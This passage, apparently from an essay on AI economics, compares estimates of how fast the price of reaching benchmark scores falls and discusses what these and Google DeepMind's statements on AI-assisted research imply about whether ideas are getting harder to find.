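The price of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this slowdown, which looks like fishing-out, may occur because companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition brings the price down. New models also keep reaching higher scores, and the prices of those scores then begin to fall rapidly too. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) reports an average price decline of about 47 per cent per quarter since 2023.

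Other measures give very different results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from more than 3,000 models, which fell by 0.73 log points, or roughly half, each year. The gap may be partly because Zhu measured prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that reached each score.

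Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens, which offset the lower price per token. A smaller cache can help make long reasoning affordable, so some of its benefit may appear as longer answers rather than lower bills.

These differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion about r. In Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI calculation, replacing the threefold gain in software efficiency with a 13-fold fall in prices would raise r from 0.96 to 2.2. Using Zhu's index instead would lower r to 0.6. Neither value is a good estimate of r for software, because both price measures include hardware and profit margins.

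Google DeepMind can observe its own research more directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and says AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. In November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

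Both statements can be true. If AI already supplies a large share of the research effort and progress still hasn't accelerated, more effort is producing the same rate of improvement, as it did with chips, which would be evidence of fishing-out. But if AI's contribution is still small compared with that of people and computing, the steady pace is only weak evidence about whether ideas are getting harder to find.
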